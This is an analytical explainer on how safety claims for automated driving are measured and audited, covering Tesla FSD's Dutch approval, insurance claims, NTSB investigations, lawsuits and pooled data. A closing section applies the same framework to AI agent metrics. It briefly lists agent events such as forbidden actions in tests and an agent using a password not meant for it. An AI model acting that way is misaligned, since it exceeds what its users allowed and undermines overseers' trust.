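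The reports never covered Tesla's customers either, because Tesla told the DMV that FSD was a Level 2 system and the testing rules apply only to automated driving. The state's best-known data on city-driving software therefore left out the largest fleet using it. As companies removed the test drivers from their cars, nobody was on board to take over, so a low count meant even less.

In April 2025 the DMV proposed to end the annual disengagement reports as part of an overhaul of its rules. Companies would instead report failures of the driving system, vehicles that become stuck on the road and hard braking, along with the miles they drive. Reports of stuck vehicles would capture some of the blocked ambulances and traffic jams that the federal order misses. They would also be less open to dispute than disengagement reports, because it is easier to tell whether a car stopped moving than whether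 a driver needed to intervene. Hard braking is easy to measure consistently across companies, but a low rate is ambiguous because a car that fails to notice a hazard doesn't brake for it.

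## How did European regulators check Tesla's data?

American regulators mostly learn how a driving system behaves once it is on sale, because carmakers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA checks them afterwards. In the European Union, a maker first needs type approval, which means that a national vehicle authority has examined a type of vehicle or component and certified that it meets European rules. RDW, the Dutch authority, issues about 50,000 of these approvals a year. American Tesla owners had driven billions of miles with FSD (Supervised) before any EU authority allowed customers to use it.

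### The exemption Tesla needed

The relevant rule is UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems. FSD (Supervised) does not comply with it, partly because the regulation assumes software that follows fixed rules, whereas Tesla's neural network learned to drive by imitating people. In its dossier, Tesla asked for five exemptions. Two would let the car start manoeuvres itself without telling drivers to put their hands on the wheel, one on highways and the other everywhere else. A third would let it start a manoeuvre even while it was warning an inattentive driver. The last two would let it corner harder than the regulation allows and exceed the speed limit in some traffic.

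Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation allows such exemptions for new technology if the system is at least as safe as one that follows the rules. Ford used the same article for BlueCruise, but only for hands-free driving on motorways. The first approval is provisional and applies in one country. Other countries can recognise it for their own roads while the European Commission prepares a vote on EU-wide approval.

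The legal test is therefore whether FSD is as safe as a driver-assistance system that complies with the regulation, whereas Tesla's marketing compares FSD with the average driver.

### What the RDW did

The RDW approved the software on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of work. It did not describe that work in some detail until June, after the Dutch infrastructure minister had explained the approval in parliament. According to the RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs with their own equipment. Testing took more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and extreme weather.

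The RDW also examined data from 1.8 million km that Tesla's test vehicles had driven in Europe with FSD. It checked how Tesla had collected the data and whether the data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and its data experts separately reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. No comparable audit of Tesla's American collision rates is known.

The RDW compared the test vehicles with the most recent Tesla models driving without FSD. This was a better match than in Tesla's American figures, where the manually driven group includes much older cars. But Tesla's European research compared the company's professional test drivers with ordinary owners, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. The RDW hasn't said which outcomes it compared.

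Crash rates can't have told it much. By Tesla's figures for the summer of 2026, manually driven Teslas in Europe have about one collision per 2.1 million km, so over the RDW's 1.8 million km an ordinary driver would have had

1.8 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 0.9 collisions

and would have had none about 40% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that FSD was no worse, the test cars would have needed about 6 million km without a collision. Tesla reports that its test fleet drove 793,000 miles (1.3 million km) in eight European countries with no collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". Ordinary drivers would also have none over that distance slightly more than half the time.

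Test runs have a similar limit. If the software had passed all 1,000, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 330. A thousand runs can show that a system often misjudges roundabouts, but they are unlikely to catch a fatal mistake that happens once in ten million kilometres. The RDW hasn't published how many runs the software failed.

### Evidence in place of crashes

Because it had data from so few kilometres, Tesla measured driving behaviour instead of crashes, counting automatic emergency braking, harsh acceleration, hard cornering, honking and indicator use. The seven traffic-safety researchers who reviewed this work for Reuters thought honking and indicator use were poor signs of crash danger and hard braking was a better one, although its relation to crash rates isn't well established. All seven said the study gave no evidence for Tesla's claim that FSD prevents fatal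 crashes.

Tesla's summary of its evidence is also more favorable than the tables beneath it. In the summary, Tesla reports 77% to 97% fewer emergency braking events in Europe than with manual driving, but that range apparently leaves out local access roads, where the test fleet had 4% more.

In more direct tests, Tesla drove fixed routes in six European cities and scored more than 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights, crossings and roundabouts. It reports an overall pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events. At roundabouts, the car passed 98.9% of 6,974 tests and failed about 77. Because Tesla chose the routes and scored the results, the study's value depends heavily on how closely the RDW checked it.

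Tesla defended its request to exceed speed limits by comparing FSD's speed with that of other traffic. In 708 randomly chosen samples in which FSD was over the detected limit, it was at or below the median speed of surrounding cars in 98% of the high-speed cases. This is reasonable evidence that the software moves with the traffic, but it doesn't address the objection of officials who think a car should not break the limit at all.

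### The marketing figures

Tesla also sent European officials the American figures from its website. In a November 2024 letter to the RDW, it linked to its safety report and wrote that "increased usage" of FSD "leads to safer roads", according to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, published on 15 June 2026. Days after the Dutch approval, a Tesla policy manager sent Swedish regulators the slides with the sevenfold claim.

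Some evidence supports the RDW's statement that it does not rely on such figures. The RDW had said in April that American and European cars run different software and that the two versions of FSD are not comparable. In August, Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reported that the Norwegian road authority, which has seen data from the Dutch assessment, said they are "not the same as what Tesla publishes on its website". The Norwegian authority told drivers by email that Tesla's public statistics make the cars look safer than the regulators' data do, but it didn't say by how much.

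The warning about software versions also weakens Tesla's dossier. Its collision rates for FSD come from North America, and one of its studies compares American cars using FSD with manually driven cars in Europe. Differences between those groups could come from the roads, the drivers or the software. Tesla's figures on driver attentiveness during lane changes also come from the North American version of its driver monitoring.

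The marketing figures may have mattered more in countries that did little testing of their own. In May, a Greek regulator said the country aimed to approve FSD and cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" showing a very significant drop in accidents. The Greek transport ministry would not say whether he meant Tesla's safety report. In Norway, several Tesla owners quoted the report in emails to the road authority. Stein-Helge Mundal, an official there, replied that the figures "are self-produced" and hard to relate to official accident statistics.

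### Pressure during the review

The emails Reuters obtained show Tesla trying to narrow the Dutch examination. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in November 2024 a Tesla employee told the RDW that starting vehicle tests that month was "mission critical for our leadership". Carmakers in Europe pay for their own reviews, and in April 2025 Tesla objected to a bill of €365,000 for five months of work, saying it would not pay until it had an hour-by-hour account for every RDW employee on the project. A week later an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority might "adjust or reduce the required effort".

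Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an inspector travelling to watch the tests, and the RDW offered to observe some of them remotely. Five experts on automated vehicle regulation told Reuters that the tone of the exchanges made them doubt the RDW's impartiality. The RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of assessment and doesn't compromise its independence.

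Some of this is ordinary haggling. Disputing an invoice doesn't weaken an inspection, and the RDW still took until April 2026 to decide, although it had expected Tesla to demonstrate compliance in February. The exchange about software updates is more troubling, because test results for one version may not hold for the next. When Tesla resisted a meeting on how it sends new software to its cars, an RDW employee answered that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details". The RDW does review at least some software changes, since it approved a set of them in November.

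### What the public can see

In April, the RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, summed up its position as "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively", according to Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026). The authority says it must protect commercially sensitive information, and regulators in six other European countries, including Germany, Norway and Denmark, gave Reuters the same reason for releasing nothing.

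Tesla had pressed for secrecy from the start. In April 2025 a Tesla employee asked the RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document, and said the company could provide no more information until the matter was clear. The RDW says it makes its own decisions about trade secrets and hasn't withheld anything at Tesla's request.

Some of the evidence could reveal how the software works, but a competitor would probably learn little from the number of test runs that FSD failed or the criteria for failing. Oliver Carsten, a University of Leeds professor who has helped draft European rules on automated driving, sees no reason to keep the test details secret.

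Tesla then weakened the case for confidentiality by publishing the dossier as a dashboard on 1 September 2026, about five months after sharing it with EU regulators. According to Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*, the company described the dossier as "one of the key pieces of evidence" behind the Dutch approval. The RDW's own findings remained confidential.

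| Evidence | Who produced it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs on tracks and public roads | RDW | The number, the hours and the general conditions |
| Driving data from Tesla's European test vehicles | Tesla, checked by the RDW | Tesla's own tables, since September 2026 |
| Review of Tesla's data collection and statistics | RDW | That it took place and that the RDW was satisfied |
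| Monthly reports since approval | Tesla | Occasional totals from the RDW and Tesla |

An outsider can therefore recalculate Tesla's rates but can't tell which of them the RDW confirmed, corrected or set aside.

The RDW also changed its conclusion from April, when it wrote that strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", to "at least as safe as" in June. The June wording is close to the legal test for an exemption, so the change may only be a legal correction. The RDW published no evidence for either version.

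### Monthly reports

After approval, the RDW required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. If the reports raise concerns, the RDW can investigate further or impose measures on Tesla.

The authority may learn more about crashes from this monitoring than it did in the 18 months before approval. Between late July and late August, customers in the five countries that then allowed FSD drove about 36 million km with it, roughly 20 times the distance in the RDW's European test data. Manual driving would produce about 17 collisions over that distance on average, so a software version that doubled that rate would show up in the data within a month.

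The arrangement is less clear outside the Netherlands. A Swiss official asked in July whether the RDW would analyse the reports for countries that had adopted its approval. According to ETSC (2026), the RDW replied that if a situation arose in one of those countries, it would discuss it with that country's authorities.

### Objections

The European Transport Safety Council sent the RDW nine questions within a week of the approval. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it asked for evidence that the system makes "a positive contribution to road safety" beyond what the automatic braking and lane-keeping already compulsory in Europe provide. It pointed to American research that found no convincing evidence of such a benefit. That research mostly concerned other systems, and its findings don't show harm. But the RDW claimed a benefit and hasn't published the data to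 support it.

In its June explanation, the RDW answered ETSC's question about monitoring after approval. It did not mention NHTSA's investigations of FSD, which concern red lights and the software's failure to warn drivers when glare or dirt degrades its cameras. It also did not explain how it had assessed whether drivers come to rely too much on the system over weeks and months, which is hard to measure in a test programme with professional drivers. Tesla reports that over 90% of its European test drivers made at least one safety check, such as a glance at a mirror, before the car crossed a lane line. It concludes that FSD does not make drivers complacent, but these drivers were checking the car as part of their job.

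In June ETSC urged transport ministers to wait for answers independent of the manufacturer and for safety evidence from Dutch roads. In *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), ETSC also asked who would investigate a serious crash, since Europe has no equivalent of the American NTSB. It wants independent investigations with published findings, as in aviation.

The Nordic authorities raised more practical concerns. Hans Nordin of the Swedish Transport Agency was "quite surprised" that Tesla let the system speed, and said the rules should not permit it. Jukka Juhola, a Finnish official, asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads with an 80 km/h limit. Others asked about moose and about drivers who bypass the safeguards against phone use.

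The same officials also praised the software. Frank Schack Rasmussen, a Danish regulator, wrote that the cars "did perform very well" in Copenhagen's rush hour. Finland's transport agency said the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver, but doubted that drivers could safely take over after a sudden mistake. Denmark recognised the Dutch approval in June, although the Danish motoring association FDM said its assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour.

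France objected to the speeding and the driver monitoring, and said in July that it would not approve the system as it stood. Tesla then changed the system, and *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reported on 3 November that the RDW had approved the new settings. Drivers can now let the car go at most 10% over the speed limit, down from 50%, which lowers the maximum on a 50 km/h street from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the margin also returns to zero each time the car starts, drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and inattentive drivers are warned sooner.

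These changes came from regulators' objections to how the car behaves, not from crash statistics. Because of the changes, the test data behind the April approval and Tesla's European collision figures up to August come from a system with looser settings than the one countries will vote on.

### The vote

By early December, twelve EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval, the most populous being Italy. Supporting governments mostly argue that the RDW has already done the work. The system is meant to operate this way, since it would make little sense for 27 authorities to repeat the same tests. But because the approvals aren't independent checks, most of the other countries would also have missed anything the RDW missed.

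EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, made up of national officials, decides on approval and did not vote at two earlier meetings. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the committee's December meeting had moved from the 1st to the 15th. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, and the Commission wrote in a letter that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary before an EU-wide release.

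France and Germany together have about a third of the EU's population, so Tesla could hardly win the EU vote without at least one of them. On 4 December the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said that France would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). His ministry has asked Tesla to monitor the rollout in France more closely and respond quickly to French drivers' feedback. Germany had not recognised the Dutch approval by early December, and Sweden indicated in June that it might vote against because of how the system handles speed limits.

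If the committee approves the system, Tesla can offer it in every member state. If it votes against, the national approvals lapse after six months, including the Dutch one.

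## Who else can check a company's figures?

The RDW could examine Tesla's data because Tesla needed its approval, and IIHS could recount Waymo's crashes because Waymo publishes its mileage. Most companies' figures meet neither condition. To check those, outsiders need evidence from insurers, lawsuits, other carmakers or drivers.

### Liability claims against Waymo

American car policies cover two kinds of loss, as Huang explains in *Auto insurance*. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, and third-party cover pays for injuries and damage to others when the policyholder is liable. The number of third-party claims is therefore a rough count of the crashes a driver caused, and insurers have a financial reason to determine fault correctly.

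Swiss Re, which insures other insurance companies, used such claims to assess Waymo in a study its researchers wrote with Waymo employees. The study covered 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, according to Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024). The human baseline came from Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles. The ranges in the table account only for chance variation in Waymo's counts.

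| Type of claim | Waymo's claims | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% range | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% | 90% |

The last column compares Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 that have features such as automatic emergency braking. Its percentages imply that those cars would have had about 64 property claims and 20 injury claims over the same distance, roughly a sixth and a quarter fewer, respectively, than the whole fleet. Tesla's figures imply a far wider gap, in which the average American vehicle has 3.3 times as many major collisions per mile as a manually driven Tesla with active safety features. Liability claims and airbag crashes are different events, but the contrast adds to the suspicion that much of Tesla's gap comes from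 mismatched definitions.

Liability claims also have biases. People can file them months or years after a crash, which favours a new fleet over a baseline whose claims have mostly come in. Both of Waymo's injury claims were still open when the study appeared. Three more injury claims would have lowered the reduction from 92% to 81%. Private settlements create a bias in the other direction. Some drivers settle small crashes privately to avoid a higher premium, but someone hit by a robotaxi has no such reason to avoid filing a claim.

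Claims also leave out most of the crashes in which Waymo's cars aren't at fault. At Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, its cars would have had about 17 injury crashes over the distance in the study, compared with two injury claims. This makes the study a useful complement to Waymo's crash rates, which count crashes regardless of fault. The study doesn't check the mileage, which again came from Waymo.

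An earlier Swiss Re study covered 3.8 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on pricing insurance for automated vehicles. In June 2026, the paper still cited the 25.3-million-mile results, although Waymo has now driven more than ten times as far. At the same claim rates, Waymo would have had about 21 injury claims over 271.3 million miles, and the range around the 92% figure would narrow to about 88% to 95%.

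Other insurers want that larger body of evidence before they change their prices. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade association of American insurers, wants credible data on how often automated cars cause losses, how large those losses are, what they cost to repair, and what causes them.

### Prices and loss ratios

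An insurer loses money if it underestimates risk, so its prices are also some evidence of how safe a system is. In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade cut its per-mile rate by about 50% for miles that Teslas drive with FSD. Lemonade uses vehicle data from Tesla to tell human driving from automated driving, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurtech Lemonade Starts Autonomous Car Product With Tesla's Data* (2026). Reuters noted at the launch that it was unclear what data Lemonade had.

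Lemonade's discount can make business sense even if the software prevents no crashes. FSD miles would be cheaper than average to insure because so many of them are on highways. At the 2025 collision rates of manually driven Teslas, FSD's mix of roads alone would make its miles about 23% less risky. Good weather and careful owners could account for some of the rest of the discount. Lemonade may also have wanted to attract Tesla owners. Its claims record over the next few years would be better evidence than the price.

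Tesla sells insurance, and its insurance companies' accounts are public. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Premiums Soared in 2025 With Loss Ratios Worse Than Industry* (2026) reports that Tesla Insurance Co. had a loss ratio above 115 in both 2024 and 2025, meaning more than $1.15 in claims for every dollar of premium. That could mean that Teslas crash often, that repairs cost a lot, or that Tesla charges too little.

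A loss ratio can also change for accounting reasons. At another of Tesla's insurers, Tesla Property & Casualty, the ratio fell from 88.4% in the first half of 2025 to 30.6% in the first half of 2026. A new way of estimating what open claims will cost reduced losses by $37.2 million, according to Coverager's *Tesla's licensed carriers report Q2 2026 results*. The insurer's reported profit implies premiums of about $102 million, so the new estimates explain about 36 points of the 58-point drop. A loss ratio, whether high or low, is weak evidence of how often the cars crash.

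### Does partial automation reduce claims?

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, collects claims data from insurers that cover more than 85% of the American market for private cars. Its tables compare models by how often owners claim and how much each claim costs. HLDI adjusts the results for factors that include the driver's age, gender and marital status, the state and the population density, according to IIHS's *Insurance losses by make and model*. Tesla adjusts for none of these in its crash rates. Koopman reads the tables as showing that Tesla's loss rates are "nothing special" and its record on injury and medical claims is lacklustre.

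However, the tables measure exposure in insured vehicle years, so a car that covers 20,000 miles a year counts the same as one that covers 5,000. They also reflect the car and its typical owner, whether or not the owner uses FSD, so even a very good driving system would barely change them if few owners used it.

HLDI can better estimate a feature's effect by comparing cars of the same model with and without it. Its 2018 analysis of Tesla Model S cars from model years 2014 to 2016 found that the combined crash avoidance features reduced claims for damage and injuries to others. The benefit of adding Autopilot was limited to collision claims, which pay for damage to the owner's car, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Reports Tesla Model S with Advanced Features Have Fewer Physical Damage* (2018).

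Studies of Nissan and BMW cars had similar results. IIHS (2024) reported that Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer property damage claims. Adding Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, did not reduce claims further. BMWs with the warning and braking features had 13% fewer property damage claims, and adding BMW's partial automation did not significantly reduce them further.

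Lennox and colleagues had counted BMW's system among those associated with fewer claims. The two interpretations probably differ because IIHS asked what the system adds beyond the other features sold with it.

Claims data could miss a real benefit because they don't record the type of road or whether the system was on. In 2021, interstates carried 26% of American traffic but had 10% of the crashes. If owners used a system on every interstate mile and it prevented half of their interstate crashes, their total crashes would fall by 5%. To detect a drop that small, HLDI would need about 6,000 claims in each group.

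Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, tried to find such a hidden benefit. She took police reports from 17 states and kept only rear-end and lane-departure crashes on limited-access roads, where partial automation should help most. She didn't need mileage from the carmakers. HLDI had bought odometer readings from CARFAX, a company that sells vehicle histories, and estimated the distance as

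miles = (later reading − earlier reading) ÷ days between them × days insured

Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer rear-end crashes than cars with no crash avoidance features, compared with 49% fewer for Rogues with only collision warning and emergency braking. That is an apparent further reduction of about a quarter (0.38 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.75).

Cicchino then looked at the same cars on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Below 37 mph, ProPILOT's lane centring works only behind another vehicle, so drivers would get little from it there. The cars with ProPILOT did just as well on those roads, so something other than the system was probably responsible. Cicchino found that the differences were greatest in the dark and that Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good headlights, which makes headlights a likely explanation.

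Researchers call this kind of test a negative control. They look for an effect where the supposed cause can't be at work, and if they find one, something else must be producing it. Tesla could run one by comparing the crash rates of owners who use FSD with those of other owners, counting only miles driven manually. If FSD users crash less even with the software off, part of FSD's apparent advantage comes from the drivers.

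Cicchino concluded that there is "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes in the real world. The cars in these studies were five to eleven years old in 2024, and their systems could do much less than FSD, so the conclusion is weak evidence about Tesla's current software. But claims data can detect a benefit where one exists. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reported that HLDI's study of Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023 found 13% fewer property damage claims with automatic emergency braking alone and up to 39% fewer with a full package of features. Drivers don't have to switch on most of those features for each trip.

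### Crash investigators

Insurance data cover millions of cars in little detail, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board studies a few crashes closely, combining the car's records with evidence about the driver, the road and the other vehicles. On 31 March 2026, according to Axios, the board concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's BlueCruise had contributed to two fatal crashes. The board called for stricter performance standards for such systems and for better driver monitoring.

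This kind of investigation can separate the driver's part in a crash from the system's, which a published crash rate for a Level 2 car can't do. It can also uncover failures that no crash rate would show, such as Ford's late discovery of both crashes. But the board can't work out from two crashes how often BlueCruise drivers become overreliant, or how many crashes the system prevented. The board also chooses which crashes to investigate, often because they are severe or involve new technology, so its cases are a poor sample of what usually goes wrong.

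### The Benavides data

Lawyers who sue a company can demand internal records that researchers can't get. In 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a parked Chevrolet in Florida. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, admitted to being distracted. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla, and their lawyers asked for the data the car had recorded.

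Tesla said it couldn't find the data, so the lawyers turned to greentheonly, a hacker who recovers data from damaged Teslas. The hacker opened a copy of the contents of the car's Autopilot computer and within minutes found the key data, marked for deletion. The copy also confirmed that Tesla had received a "collision snapshot" from the car, according to the Washington Post account quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*. Electrek (2025), drawing on the trial transcripts, reported that the car sent the snapshot about three minutes after the crash.

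Tesla later acknowledged in court that the data had been on its servers all along, The Spokesman-Review reported. The company said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the evidence was there, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Electrek called the episode a cover-up.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla partly liable. It awarded $42.5 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Tesla called the verdict wrong. On design, the plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that the jury accepted both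 arguments. It also notes that the plaintiffs suggested at trial that Tesla had deleted data.

Koopman takes the episode, together with NHTSA's inquiry into late reports, as a reason to distrust any Tesla claim that depends on crash counts. The case may not support that conclusion, because the car did transmit its data, so Tesla's automatic count could have included the crash even while the company was telling the plaintiffs that it had no data. The case is much stronger evidence of how Tesla responds to outsiders who ask for its records, which nobody could have learned from its published rates.

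In an earlier case that depended on missing evidence, a California jury in 2023 cleared Tesla over the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left a freeway and hit a tree. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched Autopilot on (Fortune, 2023).

Few crashes reach court, because a lawsuit requires a serious injury or death, a lawyer willing to take on the cost, and often years of patience from the family. Many of these cases settle, and the evidence can then stay private. Tesla still has the information, and Koopman points out that the company could get a good idea of how many people have died in crashes involving FSD just from the lawsuits it receives.

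### Auditing the argument

All of these checks depend on crashes that have already happened. Before a product goes on the road, a reviewer can examine the company's reasons for believing it is safe. Engineers set out those reasons in a safety case, a structured argument that connects a main claim to supporting claims and then to evidence. The main claim might be "this robotaxi is safe enough to operate in Phoenix without a driver".

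One supporting claim might be that the car detects pedestrians at night in time to stop. The evidence could be track tests, simulations and logs from supervised driving. A reviewer would ask whether the tests included people in dark clothes, whether the car also stops in time on wet roads, and what the company would do if the detection rate fell after an update.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists hazards and topics that such a safety case has to address for vehicles and other products that work without human supervision. Koopman led the drafting. Under the standard, companies can choose their own technology and testing methods, but they should keep checking their assumptions after launch. FSD (Supervised) is outside its scope because a human supervises the car.

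An audit against UL 4600 examines a company's argument that its system is safe, known as a safety case, and doesn't measure a crash rate. A company could pass without driving any miles on public roads, and passing would not confirm any percentage on its website. The method is best at finding omissions. If a safety case left out school buses, an assessor could raise the problem before any car drove past one with its stop arm out. An outside assessor could also question Waymo's acceptance criteria for new software releases.

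Audits can fail too. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and the defence company QinetiQ had signed it off as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that more than 40% of the hazards in the safety case had remained open and that QinetiQ had not checked the work properly. The Ministry of Defence had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because of its long service record.

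A company that commissions an audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. It can announce that it passed without releasing the safety case or the auditor's objections, and the public would then know roughly as little about the audit as it does about the RDW's tests of FSD.

### Carmakers' pooled data

Carmakers may be more willing to share data if rivals and journalists can't see it. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which NHTSA and the non-profit research organisation MITRE set up in 2018, works on this principle. Carmakers volunteer data on which cars have which features, and MITRE combines this data with police crash reports and publishes joint results.

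The partnership's latest study, from January 2025, covered 21.2 million crashes and 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. Automatic emergency braking improved over that time, and in newer models it cut crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead by up to 52%, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). The study included more than twice as many vehicle models as the partnership's first study, in 2022.

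The 52% and HLDI's 13% for Mazdas can both be correct because they measure different events. Property damage claims include scrapes in car parks, sideswipes and many other crashes that emergency braking can't prevent. The same gap appears within one model, the Nissan Rogue, which had 49% fewer rear-end crashes but only 8% fewer property damage claims, and a carmaker could truthfully advertise either number.

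Studies of crash avoidance features can also work without mileage data. Analysts often compare the crashes a feature should prevent with crashes it can't affect, such as being hit from behind while stopped, which they use as a proxy for the amount of driving. In an invented example, cars without emergency braking run into another car 1,000 times and cars with it do so 500 times, while each group is hit from behind 1,000 times. The feature has therefore halved the crashes it targets. This method works less well for FSD, because the software controls the whole drive and could affect almost every kind of crash, including how often other cars hit the car from behind.

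Pooling gives the partnership enough crash data to study features that any one maker would struggle to evaluate alone. But a joint result doesn't show buyers whose system works best, and a poor system can go unnoticed when its results are combined with those of several good ones. Participation is voluntary, so makers with weak systems may stay out.

NHTSA's *PARTS* says the partnership aims to study automated driving systems "one day". To evaluate Level 2 systems as well as it has evaluated emergency braking, the partnership would need carmakers to add records of when drivers switched the systems on. Tesla already has such records, and other makers that collect data from their vehicles may have them too. If MITRE held these records, it could calculate crash rates by road type for every participating maker without publishing any company's raw data.

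### Drivers' logs and outside road tests

Tesla owners also log their drives on the FSD Community Tracker, a volunteer website, where they record when they took over from the software and which takeovers they consider critical to safety. Readers can sort the results by software version, which NHTSA's public files don't allow because Tesla redacts that field. The logs also include mistakes that drivers caught, which Tesla's collision rates leave out.

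The volunteers choose which drives to log, and this can distort the result a great deal. If critical takeovers are rare, then approximately

logged rate = true rate × (share of drives with a takeover that owners log ÷ share of other drives that they log)

An owner who logs every frightening drive but only one in four uneventful ones makes the software look four times worse than it is. An enthusiast who leaves out a bad drive because the mistake seemed like a fluke makes it look better than it is. More volunteers wouldn't remove this bias. Apps that automatically record every drive solve the problem of missing drives, but the owners who sign up may not be typical.

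Owners must also judge what would have happened if they hadn't taken over. When a car seems slow to brake, a nervous driver might take over and mark the event as critical, while an experienced one waits and finds that it stops in time. California's disengagement reports had the same weakness.

The logs may still be useful for comparing versions if the same people keep logging in the same way. Updates tend to reach enthusiasts first, so a fair comparison would follow individual owners from one version to the next. It would also account for changes in where they drive, since owners who trust a new version may start using it on harder roads.

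Testers who aren't customers can avoid some of these problems by choosing routes in advance and recording everything. A Belgian road-safety group found that FSD frequently exceeded speed limits and tried to overtake cyclists on streets where that is illegal, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). A small test can quickly reveal common faults like these, which wouldn't appear in Tesla's figures unless they led to a collision. Tesla has since reduced how far drivers can let the car exceed the limit, but that doesn't help if the car misreads the sign.

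The table sets these methods against the four parts of a safety claim.

| Method | Event | Exposure | Baseline | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability claims (Swiss Re) | Crashes that led to a claim against the driver or operator | Waymo's own mileage | Swiss Re's records of human drivers | All software versions together; late claims may be missing |
| Comparisons by equipment (HLDI, Cicchino) | Insurance claims or police-reported crashes | Insured vehicle years, or miles from odometer readings | The same models without the feature | Several years behind the newest systems |
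| NTSB investigations | A few crashes, in detail | None | None | About two years after the BlueCruise crashes |
| Lawsuits | Single crashes, with access to company records | None | None | Six years after the Benavides crash |
| Safety-case audits | Hazards, before they cause crashes | None, though the auditor can ask what the tests covered | The safety target in the company's argument | Before launch, and again if the company updates the case |
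| Pooled data (PARTS) | Police-reported crashes of the type a feature should prevent | Vehicles by equipment, from the carmakers | Vehicles without the feature | Model years 2015 to 2023 |
| Crowdsourced logs | Takeovers that drivers consider critical | Miles that volunteers log | Earlier software versions | Nearly current, and separate for each version |

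## Do AI companies' figures about their agents have the same problems?

AI companies' figures about their agents have the same four parts as a carmaker's crash rate: an event, an exposure, a baseline and a period. An agent works by calling tools, for example to run code, browse the web or send a message, and one task may take many calls.

The event, exposure, baseline and period are harder to settle for agents than for cars. The event may be a user's interruption, a forbidden action in a test or a break-in at another company. The exposure may be an hour, a session, a task or a single tool call, and tasks can range from correcting a typo to writing a compiler. There is no good human baseline, because nobody publishes figures such as how often human programmers use a password that wasn't meant for them, so companies tend to compare a model with their own earlier models. The period is short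 because a new model often replaces the old one within months.

### How long Claude Code works alone

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Its headline finding was that, among the longest-running sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping had nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

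Anthropic measures a turn from when Claude begins working on a request until it finishes, asks a question or is cut off by the user. The doubling applies to the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds. The median turn took about 45 seconds, as it had for months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. Anthropic discloses all this and has a reason to look at the extreme, because the longest turns come from the most ambitious uses. But someone who reads only the headline could conclude that agents in general had begun to work alone for twice as long.

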